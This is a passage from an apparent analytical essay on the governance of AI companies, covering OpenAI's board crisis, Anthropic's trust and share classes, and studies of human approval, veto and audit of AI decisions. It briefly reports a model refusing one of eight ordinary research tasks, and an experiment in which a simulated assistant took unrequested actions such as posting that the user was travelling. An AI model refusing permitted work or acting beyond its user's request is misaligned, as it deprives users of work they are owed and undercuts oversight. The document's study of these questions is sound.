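OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, but donations did not cover the cost of its research. In 2019 its directors moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion and later committed up to $13 billion, for a 49% stake. The subsidiary capped investors' profits at a multiple of what they put in and advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

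The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit fully controlled its subsidiary. They chose their own successors, and no investor could remove them. Their mission was to build safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and ensure it benefited all of humanity. Unlike the Ben & Jerry's guardians, they had formal control over the staff and the money.

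On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed him from the board. Accounts differ on whether the chair, Greg Brockman, resigned in protest or was removed as chair first and then resigned. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fried and Reiter also cite press reports of a worry that he was releasing products too quickly to be safe, and of a clash with a director, Helen Toner, over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. They accept that personal dislike may have played a part.

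Microsoft heard about the dismissal only minutes beforehand. It and other investors pressed for Altman's return but had no votes to force it. The employees had more power. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues, and on 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned and Altman came back. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who had helped to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

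OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. On 22 November the board gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, all but one of the directors who had dismissed him agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

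OpenAI's board gave in within five days without losing any of its legal powers. It could still choose the chief executive, but 91% of the staff could make its choice worthless by moving to a company that already had the money and computers to employ them. A board that insisted on human approvals could face the same threat from engineers who thought the approvals were holding back their work.

Sutskever and Mira Murati, who had briefly replaced Altman, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter count both among the more safety-minded researchers and conclude that OpenAI may well have become less safe. That is plausible but hard to establish. Both had signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and they might have left even if the board had never acted.

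### Musk's bid and the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would own a large stake, and the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of others the company affects. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on an end to the profit cap.

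Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling interest in February 2025. The directors unanimously refused. A nonprofit has no shareholders who could accept a tender offer, so Musk could not bypass the directors. But his offer made the conversion more awkward, because it suggested a price for the control the nonprofit was about to give up. His lawyers said he would withdraw it if OpenAI abandoned the conversion.

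The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit's board special voting rights, which would let it outvote large investors after the conversion. Like the founder's shares at Northgate, these votes would have protected the directors from a hostile bidder but would not have obliged them to stand up to Altman or Microsoft.

The conversion needed the approval of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit. After talks with them, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the profit cap and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26% of the new company, Microsoft owns 27%, and employees and other investors own the remaining 47%. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation has considerable powers:

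- It appoints every director of the company and can remove any of them.
- It can veto certain major transactions and any change to the company's public benefit.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of an AI model, even one that the company's own risk limits would allow.

OpenAI's corporate charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Investors holding two-thirds of the shares not held by the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve-month period, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. If votes match shareholdings, Microsoft has about 36% of these votes, so the other investors cannot remove a director without its support.

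Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians are about as free to override investors as they were in 2023. The guardians may not want to, however, because mostly the same people run the company and decide whether to overrule it. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that Altman selected the current board. The attorneys general did require the chair of the safety committee to be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board.

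OpenAI had been prepared to end the guardians' control, and public officials stopped it. Oversight by officials is stronger protection than a takeover defence, which directors can usually drop when they like. But it depends on the attorneys general enforcing the agreement, and Fried and Reiter doubt that these officials will always have the will, means or political influence to do so. Fried told Gioino that if the structure hurt OpenAI's valuation in a stock market listing, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement.

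### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic set up its oversight body deliberately, whereas OpenAI's came from its origins as a nonprofit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which gave it the right to elect more directors as time passed and the company raised more money. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus for the company's listing explicitly denies the trustees authority over strategy and day-to-day management.

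Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates the trust's board majority to 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. In October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant. The trust had therefore lost its majority, having chosen only three of the six sitting directors. Because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, the trust's directors could not win a vote against the other three while the seat stayed empty.

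Anthropic applied in October 2026 to list its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the offering, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote |
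| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote covers most shareholder decisions, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. A majority of the founders decides how to vote their Class F share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the share follows the public vote if the founders cannot agree, and that it lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days.

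The founders' control does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Lichtenberg's figures imply that together they hold about 10% of the company. If they give away 80% of that, as pledged, they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the general vote. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company had asked its existing shareholders to approve this voting arrangement.

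### Who can remove the trust

Anthropic originally let a large enough majority of stockholders vote to end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed, according to Fried and Reiter's summary of their paper. They call this vote a kill switch. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by lawyers who worked on the design, adds that the required majority would grow over time, because the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

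Anthropic did not publish the trust's full terms. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, changing those terms before November 2025 required either 75% of voting power, excluding the trust's own stock and non-voting preferred stock, or majorities of the founders' and preferred stock. The charter that loops examined shortly before the company filed its prospectus gave shareholders no way to override the trust without its consent, so loops inferred that the removal rule must be in the trust's unpublished agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had complained about this secrecy, arguing that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

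The prospectus still lets the trust be overruled, but seemingly by different people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the trust together. Public investors do not appear to have this power. Anthropic warns them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a stockholder vote, and with at most 49.9% of the general vote they could not reach a supermajority in any vote that counts the founders' share. The 75% threshold predates the prospectus, so it does not establish what the founders and employees would need now.

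If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees have less to fear from investors and more from the people who run the company. That could help them if investors wanted to drop a safety measure and the founders wanted to keep it, but not if the founders and staff wanted to move faster than the trustees thought safe. OpenAI's employees forced out its board in 2023 although they had no legal right to remove it, whereas Anthropic's employees would have a formal role in overruling the trust.

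The trustees may also be reluctant to have such a fight. In October 2026 they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

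### The dispute with the Department of Defense

In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, gave Amodei until the end of the week to lift restrictions on military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI system, or lose a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The restriction on weapons limited delegation to AI by keeping a person in decisions to use force. The department responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued.

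Anthropic held to its position and accepted some losses, but there is little sign that the trust was the reason. Amodei led the refusal, and the trust's appointees became a majority of the board only in April. Some commentators concluded that leadership had mattered more than structure, and the timing supports them. A different chief executive could have accepted the department's terms without breaking any rule the trust enforced. The structure may have helped indirectly, for instance by attracting executives and investors who expected the company to make such sacrifices, but the dispute offers no way to test that.

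The lost contract was also a fairly small sacrifice. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, about 84 times the contract's maximum value. The supply-chain label was a much bigger threat because it could drive away other companies that work with the military. Anthropic separately faced pressure from competitors, and in the same month it relaxed a written commitment to pause work on dangerous models, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter cite.

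### Whether guardians do too little or too much

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI companies with a social mission may inevitably drift towards profit because they need enormous sums from investors and pay their staff partly in shares. The note calls these employees "superstakeholders", since the company cannot function without them and they have more to gain from profit than from the mission. Other scholars cited by Fried and Reiter add that founders and large business partners can also push a company towards profit.

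OpenAI's history fits this account well. In 2015 its stated goal was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It dropped those words in 2019, when it began taking investors' money. In 2025 it removed its profit cap and cut the reference to safety from its mission statement. Fried told Gioino that dropping the word "safely" probably matters little, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety.

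Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little but argue that they may also do too much. A company can tie managers' pay to profit, but it cannot tie guardians' pay to their benefit to humanity, which nobody can measure in the same way. If investors also cannot dismiss the guardians, they have no reward for serving the mission well and no penalty for serving it badly. Fried and Reiter think the guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI harmed or endangered investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

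An investor removal vote reduces this danger because guardians who go too far lose their positions, but it also makes them more likely to do too little. Fried expects guardians to back off when investors strongly dislike their plans, so they could push the company in a certain direction but not very far. Even that limited influence has a drawback, he told Gioino, because having to win over the trust, or the directors it appoints, can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

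The OpenAI crisis can support either side. Fried and Reiter think the directors went too far by risking the whole company to remove one man. A critic who expects drift can point out that the directors gave in to commercial pressure within a week, and that their successors are unlikely to try again. The two explanations are compatible if the underlying problem is that guardians have formal authority while employees, partners and owners have most of the real authority. Guardians may then lose their powers by using them against these groups, and those who foresee this won't act.

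Northgate's committee would face the same choice. It might lose its role if it rejected a large contract that the sales staff, the owner and the customer all wanted, but it would have no influence if it approved everything to protect that role. The Waterbury factory case suggests that guardians can sometimes take a middle course and get their way by objecting in private to a decision their owner does not care enough about to fight over.

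### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Some bodies that choose their own members have controlled large companies with outside investors for decades without such crises. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes in Hershey, the American chocolate maker, and can choose every director. A foundation chooses most of the shareholder-elected directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company.

Fried and Reiter argue that these companies are stable because their guardians need profits. The Hershey trustees must keep money flowing to a school, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation mostly funds research and other good causes, so both want much the same from the company as an outside shareholder does. The match is imperfect, since an earlier study by Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff found evidence that the trust's control of Hershey had imposed some costs on investors. But neither body's mission regularly requires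 the company to turn down profitable business.

Hershey and Novo Nordisk therefore show that a self-appointed body can keep its seats for a very long time, but not that it will keep an expensive rule. If a foundation like Novo Nordisk's owned Northgate, it could block any takeover. But if the foundation used its dividends to fund a hospital, and letting AI sign freight contracts raised profits, the trustees would have a good reason to allow it, because the hospital would get more money.

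OpenAI's Foundation also has a little of this incentive, because it owns 26% of the company and its directors decide which causes receive the proceeds. Fried and Reiter expect this to make the directors slightly less willing to sacrifice profit. They also doubt that the current directors will repeat the events of 2023 soon, because they probably got their seats partly on the expectation that they would behave differently than their predecessors.

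### How much three companies can show

Fried and Reiter point out that both companies whose investors could not remove the guardians suffered a public breakdown. Two cases are very little evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. Even if each such company had only a one-in-three chance of a breakdown, both would break down one time in nine.

The number also depends on what counts as a failure. The Ben & Jerry's board lasted two decades before its public fight with Unilever, which is longer than OpenAI or Anthropic has existed. Private successes such as the Waterbury factory are much harder to count than lawsuits and dismissals. The disputes also had different causes, and neither board was defending a rule about who makes decisions. Ben & Jerry's board tried to withdraw a product for political reasons, while OpenAI's tried to replace a chief executive it did not trust.

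Fried discloses in a note to the paper that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes it covers. This is a reason to treat the paper's harsher judgements of the guardians with some care, especially where it relies on one side's court filings. The basic facts, such as Zinger's new rights and Altman's return, do not depend on those judgements.

### When rivals take the business that guardians refuse

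Guardians who keep their power may still achieve little if other companies have no guardians. Fried and Reiter expect "unguarded" companies to rush into any profitable business that a guarded one gives up. Suppose Northgate's guardians refuse to let AI sign 20 large contracts a year, and Southline's AI system signs 18 of them instead. Northgate loses the profit on all 20, but its guardians keep only two contracts from being signed by AI.

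The effect of a refusal depends on how quickly somebody else can do what was refused. If OpenAI were two years ahead of every rival, its guardians could delay a technology by up to two years by withholding a model. Fried and Reiter argue that the benefit of withholding a model has shrunk since 2023 because competitors have caught up or even moved ahead. Engineers can also take an abandoned project to another company or start their own. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Murati set up guardians when they founded their companies.

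The Department of Defense found another supplier within hours of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced an agreement to provide AI for the department's classified networks, although it said its terms included similar limits on surveillance and weapons.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a statement that the company will not slow development of the most advanced AI unless the whole industry does. He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

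## Whether human decision-makers cost performance

Northgate's oversight penalty has so far been an assumption. Researchers have begun to measure real penalties by giving people and AI systems the same work, but few have tested a person reviewing an AI system's decisions, as an oversight body would.

### Six human boards and one AI board

The experiment closest to a boardroom comes from INSEAD, a business school in France, and the Wharton School in Pennsylvania. Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, describes how their researchers gave the same business case to six boards of human executives and a seventh board of AI chatbots. The boards worked from the same agenda for a two-hour meeting, and the researchers kept transcripts. Human experts and AI assessors then scored the boards on eight criteria:

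- decision quality
- how easily the company could carry out the decision
- collective learning
- participation by directors
- use of facts
- a fair and inclusive process
- depth of exploration
- the chair's performance

The AI board beat the human boards on almost everything. Assessors complained that the human directors circled around the options without settling on a strategy and made little use of the papers. The AI board cited figures from the documents and attached next steps to its decisions. It was weaker on the personal side of governance, such as building trust, according to INSEAD's summary, *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*

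This is weak evidence about who would run a company better. Six of the eight criteria concern the discussion, and none measures what would have happened to the company afterwards. Assessors could tell whether a decision was clear and practical, but such a decision can still badly harm the company, for example if it is to buy the wrong competitor. The comparison also used only one case and one AI board, and a board no better than the other six would have a one-in-seven chance of coming first. The executives may also have prepared less carefully than they would for a company they were legally responsible for.

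The two lead researchers, Stanislav Shekshnia and Valery Yakubovich, recommend using AI to help human boards, for instance by summarising long papers or working out alternatives to management's proposal. Yakubovich told Stern that a single AI mistake can escalate quickly, so companies need people placed where they can catch it. Some organisations have gone further, such as Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, which made an AI system called SKAI a voting director in October 2025.

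An earlier experiment measured business results rather than discussion. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes a car industry simulation in which AI models beat human participants on profit and market share but coped badly with unpredictable events. Today's models are far stronger and may cope better, but a simulation includes only the surprises its designers thought of.

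### Who designs better experiments

It can take years to find out whether a board made a good decision, but an experiment in AI research can produce a score within hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts on eight AI research problems. Each person or model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same AI coding agent did the programming for everyone. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip.

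Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to study the relevant research first. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it would typically need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the best expert 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied so much between problems. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight problems. An attempt cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including salary.

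The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Two more doublings would raise the figure from 2.3 to 9.2 by the spring of 2027. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

A laboratory that required people to design every experiment unaided would therefore perform much worse on problems like these. Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure the effect of human review, because their experts designed experiments without AI and none approved or rejected a model's proposals.

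The problems also suited AI because scoring was quick and reliable. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four problems, its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had worked with the rule. With only four problems, this drop could be due to chance. The strongest experts were also better than Claude Fable 5.1 at telling real improvements from luck. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored smaller improvements, whereas the model rarely repeated an experiment.

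TasteVal does not cover the choice of which problem to work on. Anthropic built a separate test, TASTE, from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with its preferred answers 77% of the time. *TASTE*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, reports that models do worse. But a reader pointed out that the researchers who set the answers had discussed and revised their judgements, which the models could not do. Before those discussions, the researchers agreed with one another no more often than chance. People may still be better at choosing research goals, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that AI designs efficient experiments.

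### When people overrule a recommendation

Many organisations let a computer recommend and a person decide. This helps only if people overrule recommendations that are mistaken. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a computer-scored test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they liked.

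After employers introduced the test, new employees stayed about 25% longer, a valuable gain in jobs that the median worker left after 99 days. The 445 managers differed widely in how often they overrode the test by hiring a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Managers whose override rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for about 6% less time. If managers were overriding the test because they had noticed something it missed, those who did so most should have hired the best people. Where Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour, they found no sign that overriding the test brought in more productive workers.

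Managers who overrode the hiring test most often, and so kept the most real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, made worse hires. The data include hires but not job offers, so some apparent overrides may have been second choices, hired after a higher-rated applicant said no. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that managers' private impressions may be worth more in skilled jobs.

### When people work with AI

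*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In over 95% of the human-AI combinations studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's advice. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

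The average conceals opposite results. Where people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI system was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than leaving the system alone. One of the experiments found both patterns using the same design:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
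| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's. If so, an AI system weaker than Northgate's committee would improve the committee's decisions. Once the system became stronger than the committee, the committee would start to make the system's decisions worse, even if its members were as skilled as before.

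Newer AI has not removed this problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to review 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, and the shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. People with AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, although this could reflect other features of those experiments. The review includes only peer-reviewed work, so most of the systems are probably older than those companies use now.

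Recent medical studies have similar findings. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but not demonstrably better than the AI system alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with AI advice. The physicians resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when none of its cited sources seemed to support it, but only 35% of the time when one did.

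Calling on people only when the AI system is unsure might not solve the problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two best answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. A reviewer who reaches a view before seeing the recommendation might do better, but would take longer.

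### Approval, veto and audit

Northgate's committee could review an AI system's contracts in three ways:

- **Approval:** no contract takes effect until the committee agrees to it.
- **Veto:** each contract takes effect after a fixed time, such as two hours, unless somebody stops it.
- **Audit:** the committee sets goals and limits, the system signs, and people check a sample afterwards.

In the earlier bottleneck calculation, approval took 20 of the 28 hours needed for a contract. Replacing approval with a two-hour veto period would cut the total to 10 hours, and replacing it with an audit would cut the total to 8.

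Researchers have tested approval far more than the alternatives. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system that interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, then drafted a diagnosis and treatment plan for an experienced doctor to edit and approve. The review took about 60% as long as doctors in an earlier study had taken to do a full text consultation, so approval used up more than half the time AI could have saved.

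The doctors' edits improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios, worsened it in 13 and left its quality unchanged in 43. When the same doctors edited drafts by less experienced physicians, without knowing who had written them, they improved 12 of 60, so review was more useful when the original work was worse. But the doctors often added advice to seek more urgent care and sometimes removed invented details. Either correction could save a life without changing the average score much. Current AI systems are much stronger than the one tested and may leave reviewers even less to improve.

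None of these studies tested a veto with a deadline. The study of hiring managers came closest, since they could overrule the test, but they still had to make every hire themselves. A veto could save a lot of time, but silence would count as consent, so if the committee is busy for two hours, the contract goes through unread.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared approval of every action with two designs that require less of people. The study's 113 participants supervised a simulated AI assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group was asked to approve every action, another was asked to approve only those that an AI model had flagged, and a third wrote rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action.

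| | Approves everything | Approves flagged actions | Writes rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Flagging cut the time taken by 15%, but people blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions with it. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions and three that the user wanted, and people let 46% of the seven through. Refusing every flagged action would have blocked all seven, along with the three the user wanted.

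The rule-writers mostly put off deciding, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant later asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time. Yan assigned later recruits only to this group, so the comparison is not fully randomized, and the difference between this group and the flagging group could be due to chance. Still, a board that responds to pressure by replacing approvals with a written policy may find that it still has to make most of the hard decisions itself.

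Audits take the least time, but the evidence on them is the thinnest. In the experiments in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), AI agents were told to send roughly 1% or 0.5% of customer requests to human reviewers at random. Such agents can be poor at making random choices collectively, so auditors should draw the sample themselves. No person reviewed the requests, so the experiments did not measure what an audit would catch.

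Audits are good at finding common faults in time to correct the system, but they are a poor defence against a single disaster. Suppose Northgate's system signs 10,000 contracts a year and auditors read 100 of them at random. If 5% of the contracts share a fault, the auditors have a 99% chance of seeing at least one example. If a single contract is ruinous, they have a 1% chance of reading it, and Northgate will already have signed it.

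Decisions made by AI alone may also reassure outsiders less. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), job seekers chose between descriptions of hiring processes. They chose a process 60% of the time when AI made suggestions and a person decided, and 32% of the time when AI decided alone. Human involvement raised the chance of being chosen by 27 percentage points, while a bias audit raised it by only about 7. If people act on the preferences they state, an employer that keeps human decisions might attract more applicants, which would offset part of its oversight penalty.

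### Why average accuracy misses rare disasters

Most of these studies score people and AI on average performance, which can be misleading when a few mistakes cost far more than the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues accept in their 2024 review that human involvement may be worthwhile in fields such as radiology, even if AI is more accurate on average, provided that people reduce the number of rare but very costly errors. Suppose Northgate compares two ways of handling 1,000 contracts:

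| | AI alone | AI with committee |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 980 | 960 |
| Mistakes costing $1 | 19 | 40 |
| Mistakes costing $300 | 1 | 0 |
| Total loss | $319 | $40 |

The committee is wrong twice as often, but it saves the company $279. A study of average accuracy would recommend abolishing it.

A small study comparing people with an AI system would probably miss a rare, expensive mistake. If one contract in 1,000 is ruinous, a test with 60 cases has only a 6% chance of including one. Researchers would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance. An AI system can therefore beat people in every published comparison and still be the more dangerous choice, though the same small tests could also miss disasters that people cause.

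In this example, the committee would break even if it caught 7% of the ruinous contracts, before counting any business lost to delay. People do stop some serious mistakes. In Yan's experiment, 22 of the 34 people who had to approve each action refused to let the assistant permanently delete an old work file. But seven of the 18 actions in that experiment were unrequested, whereas a director who has just approved 999 good contracts may read the next one less carefully. These studies do not measure how much less.

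A company can keep most of the protection and lose less performance by requiring approval only where a mistake would be hard to undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes stricter controls for irreversible tasks and more intensive oversight for work whose results are hard to check. It adds that companies need to know how many AI agents one person can supervise without tiring or missing errors. If only 50 of Northgate's 1,000 contracts were large enough to ruin it, the committee could read those closely while the other 950 shippers got their quotes without waiting.

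Somebody still has to choose the 50. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) tests software that learns when to involve a person, weighing accuracy against human effort. With an AI adviser that was right only about 60% of the time, the software used people heavily when their effort was given no weight, and less often and more selectively as that weight increased. Software that counted every mistake equally would drop Northgate's committee altogether, because it would treat the ruinous contract as one error in twenty. A fixed rule, such as human approval for every contract above a certain value, would avoid this as long as the board left the threshold alone.

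## Companies bought or pressed by investors to automate

A board can require people to approve every large contract only as long as the company's owners accept the cost. Takeover theory predicts that if the rule costs enough, someone will buy the company to end it, or shareholders will demand its removal. By late 2026 investors had bought dozens of service firms to automate them, and several activist funds had told boards to adopt AI faster. But most of the sellers were willing, and the activists wanted lower costs, better products or clearer plans. Neither group is known to have acted because a board insisted on human decisions.

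### Buying service firms to automate them

An AI roll-up buys many small firms in one trade and moves their work onto shared AI software. Mascarenhas and Holmes, in *Microsoft’s Former Deals Chief to Join AI Roll-Ups Rush*, call this one of the most popular private investing strategies of the past year. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, has built a $1.5 billion programme around it, according to Sourcery's *Inside General Catalyst’s $1.5B AI Roll-Up Engine*. The firm's own account, General Catalyst's *The Future of Services* (2025), describes what five of its companies had bought by August 2025:

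| Company | What it bought | Result that General Catalyst reports |
|---|---|---|
| Eudia | Johnson Hana, a legal services firm | A legal team of more than 300 people |
| Titan | RFA, an IT provider for financial firms | Setting up a new user takes minutes instead of weeks |
| Crescendo | PartnerHero, a call centre company | Gross margins rising to 60–65% or more |
| Long Lake | 18 businesses, including managers of homeowners' associations | Association managers' staff 25–30% more productive |
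| Dwelly | Six British letting agencies | Profit margins doubled where the software is fully in use |

General Catalyst wants such companies to double their profit margins, often to 30 or 40%. It gives few baselines for the results it reports, and it benefits if other investors believe them.

Thrive Holdings, an offshoot of Joshua Kushner's venture firm Thrive Capital, owns more than 70 businesses. The Next Web's *Josh Kushner raised $2bn to buy the companies AI is coming for* reports that Thrive Holdings raised over $2 billion in August 2026. Its accounting arm is Current, formerly called Crete. Its IT arm, Shield, buys stakes in small and medium-sized IT firms and uses AI to resolve support tickets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thrive Holdings Makes a $100 Million Bet on AI for IT Help* (2026). OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings and places engineers and researchers inside the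 firms Thrive buys (OpenAI, 2025).

The most detailed results come from Tax AI, a system that drafts tax returns. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) reports that it processed 7,000 returns at Crete's firms and saved accountants about a third of their preparation time. The paper also reports a rise of about 50% in throughput, but this is the same result, since accountants who spend a third less time on each return can prepare 50% more of them. At launch, a quarter of the returns had at least 75% of their fields right. Six weeks later, 86% did. Srinivasan and colleagues all work for Thrive Holdings or OpenAI, and The Next Web points out that nobody has audited Thrive's figures.

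Numica, a New York start-up, has bought seven small accounting practices from owners ready to retire. *Meet the AI company retiring your CPA* (Gioino, 2026) reports the company's claim that the profit margin at its first practice rose from 37% to 52% within two months. Some of that increase may have nothing to do with AI, because Numica also takes over each practice's billing, hiring and computer systems from the first day.

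These buyers still own a tiny part of their industries. Numica's chief executive, Slava Orekoff, says there are 87,000 small accounting firms in America. Many of the acquired firms would have found a buyer without AI. *Accounting firm M&A on the rise* (Cohn, 2026) reports that deals in the industry rose 26% in 2025 and that private equity funds drove the increase.

### Automated work, human signatures

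At the accounting firms, AI prepares the work and a person still makes the formal decision. Accountants at Crete's firms correct the drafts and approve the final filings. At Numica, a certified public accountant reviews and signs the returns. One of Thrive's founding members has said that AI will not replace professional sign-off.

We can therefore learn very little about the oversight penalty from the reported gains. Measuring it would require comparing an automated firm that keeps human approval with an equally automated firm that has dropped it. Thrive and Numica compare firms before and after automation, with a person signing in both cases. If Numica's figures are right, a firm can make much larger profits from AI while still having a person sign.

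Real authority may still be shifting to the software. PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* (2026) reports Dwelly's claim that one property manager can now oversee more than 300 homes, up from about 100. A manager who works the same hours has about a third as much time for each home. The software screens tenants as well as doing chores such as collecting rent. Having less time may do no harm where the chores are concerned, but a manager with 300 homes may start accepting whichever applicant the software recommends. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded superior loses real authority in this way.

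Customers may not notice the difference. Numica generally doesn't tell its clients that AI does much of the work, and Orekoff asks whether they would care if an accountant had used a calculator. Some probably would, since 75% of accounting clients in a survey Current commissioned in April 2026 said they preferred personal interaction to automated experiences, although 65% said AI would improve their opinion of a firm.

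### Why the sellers were willing

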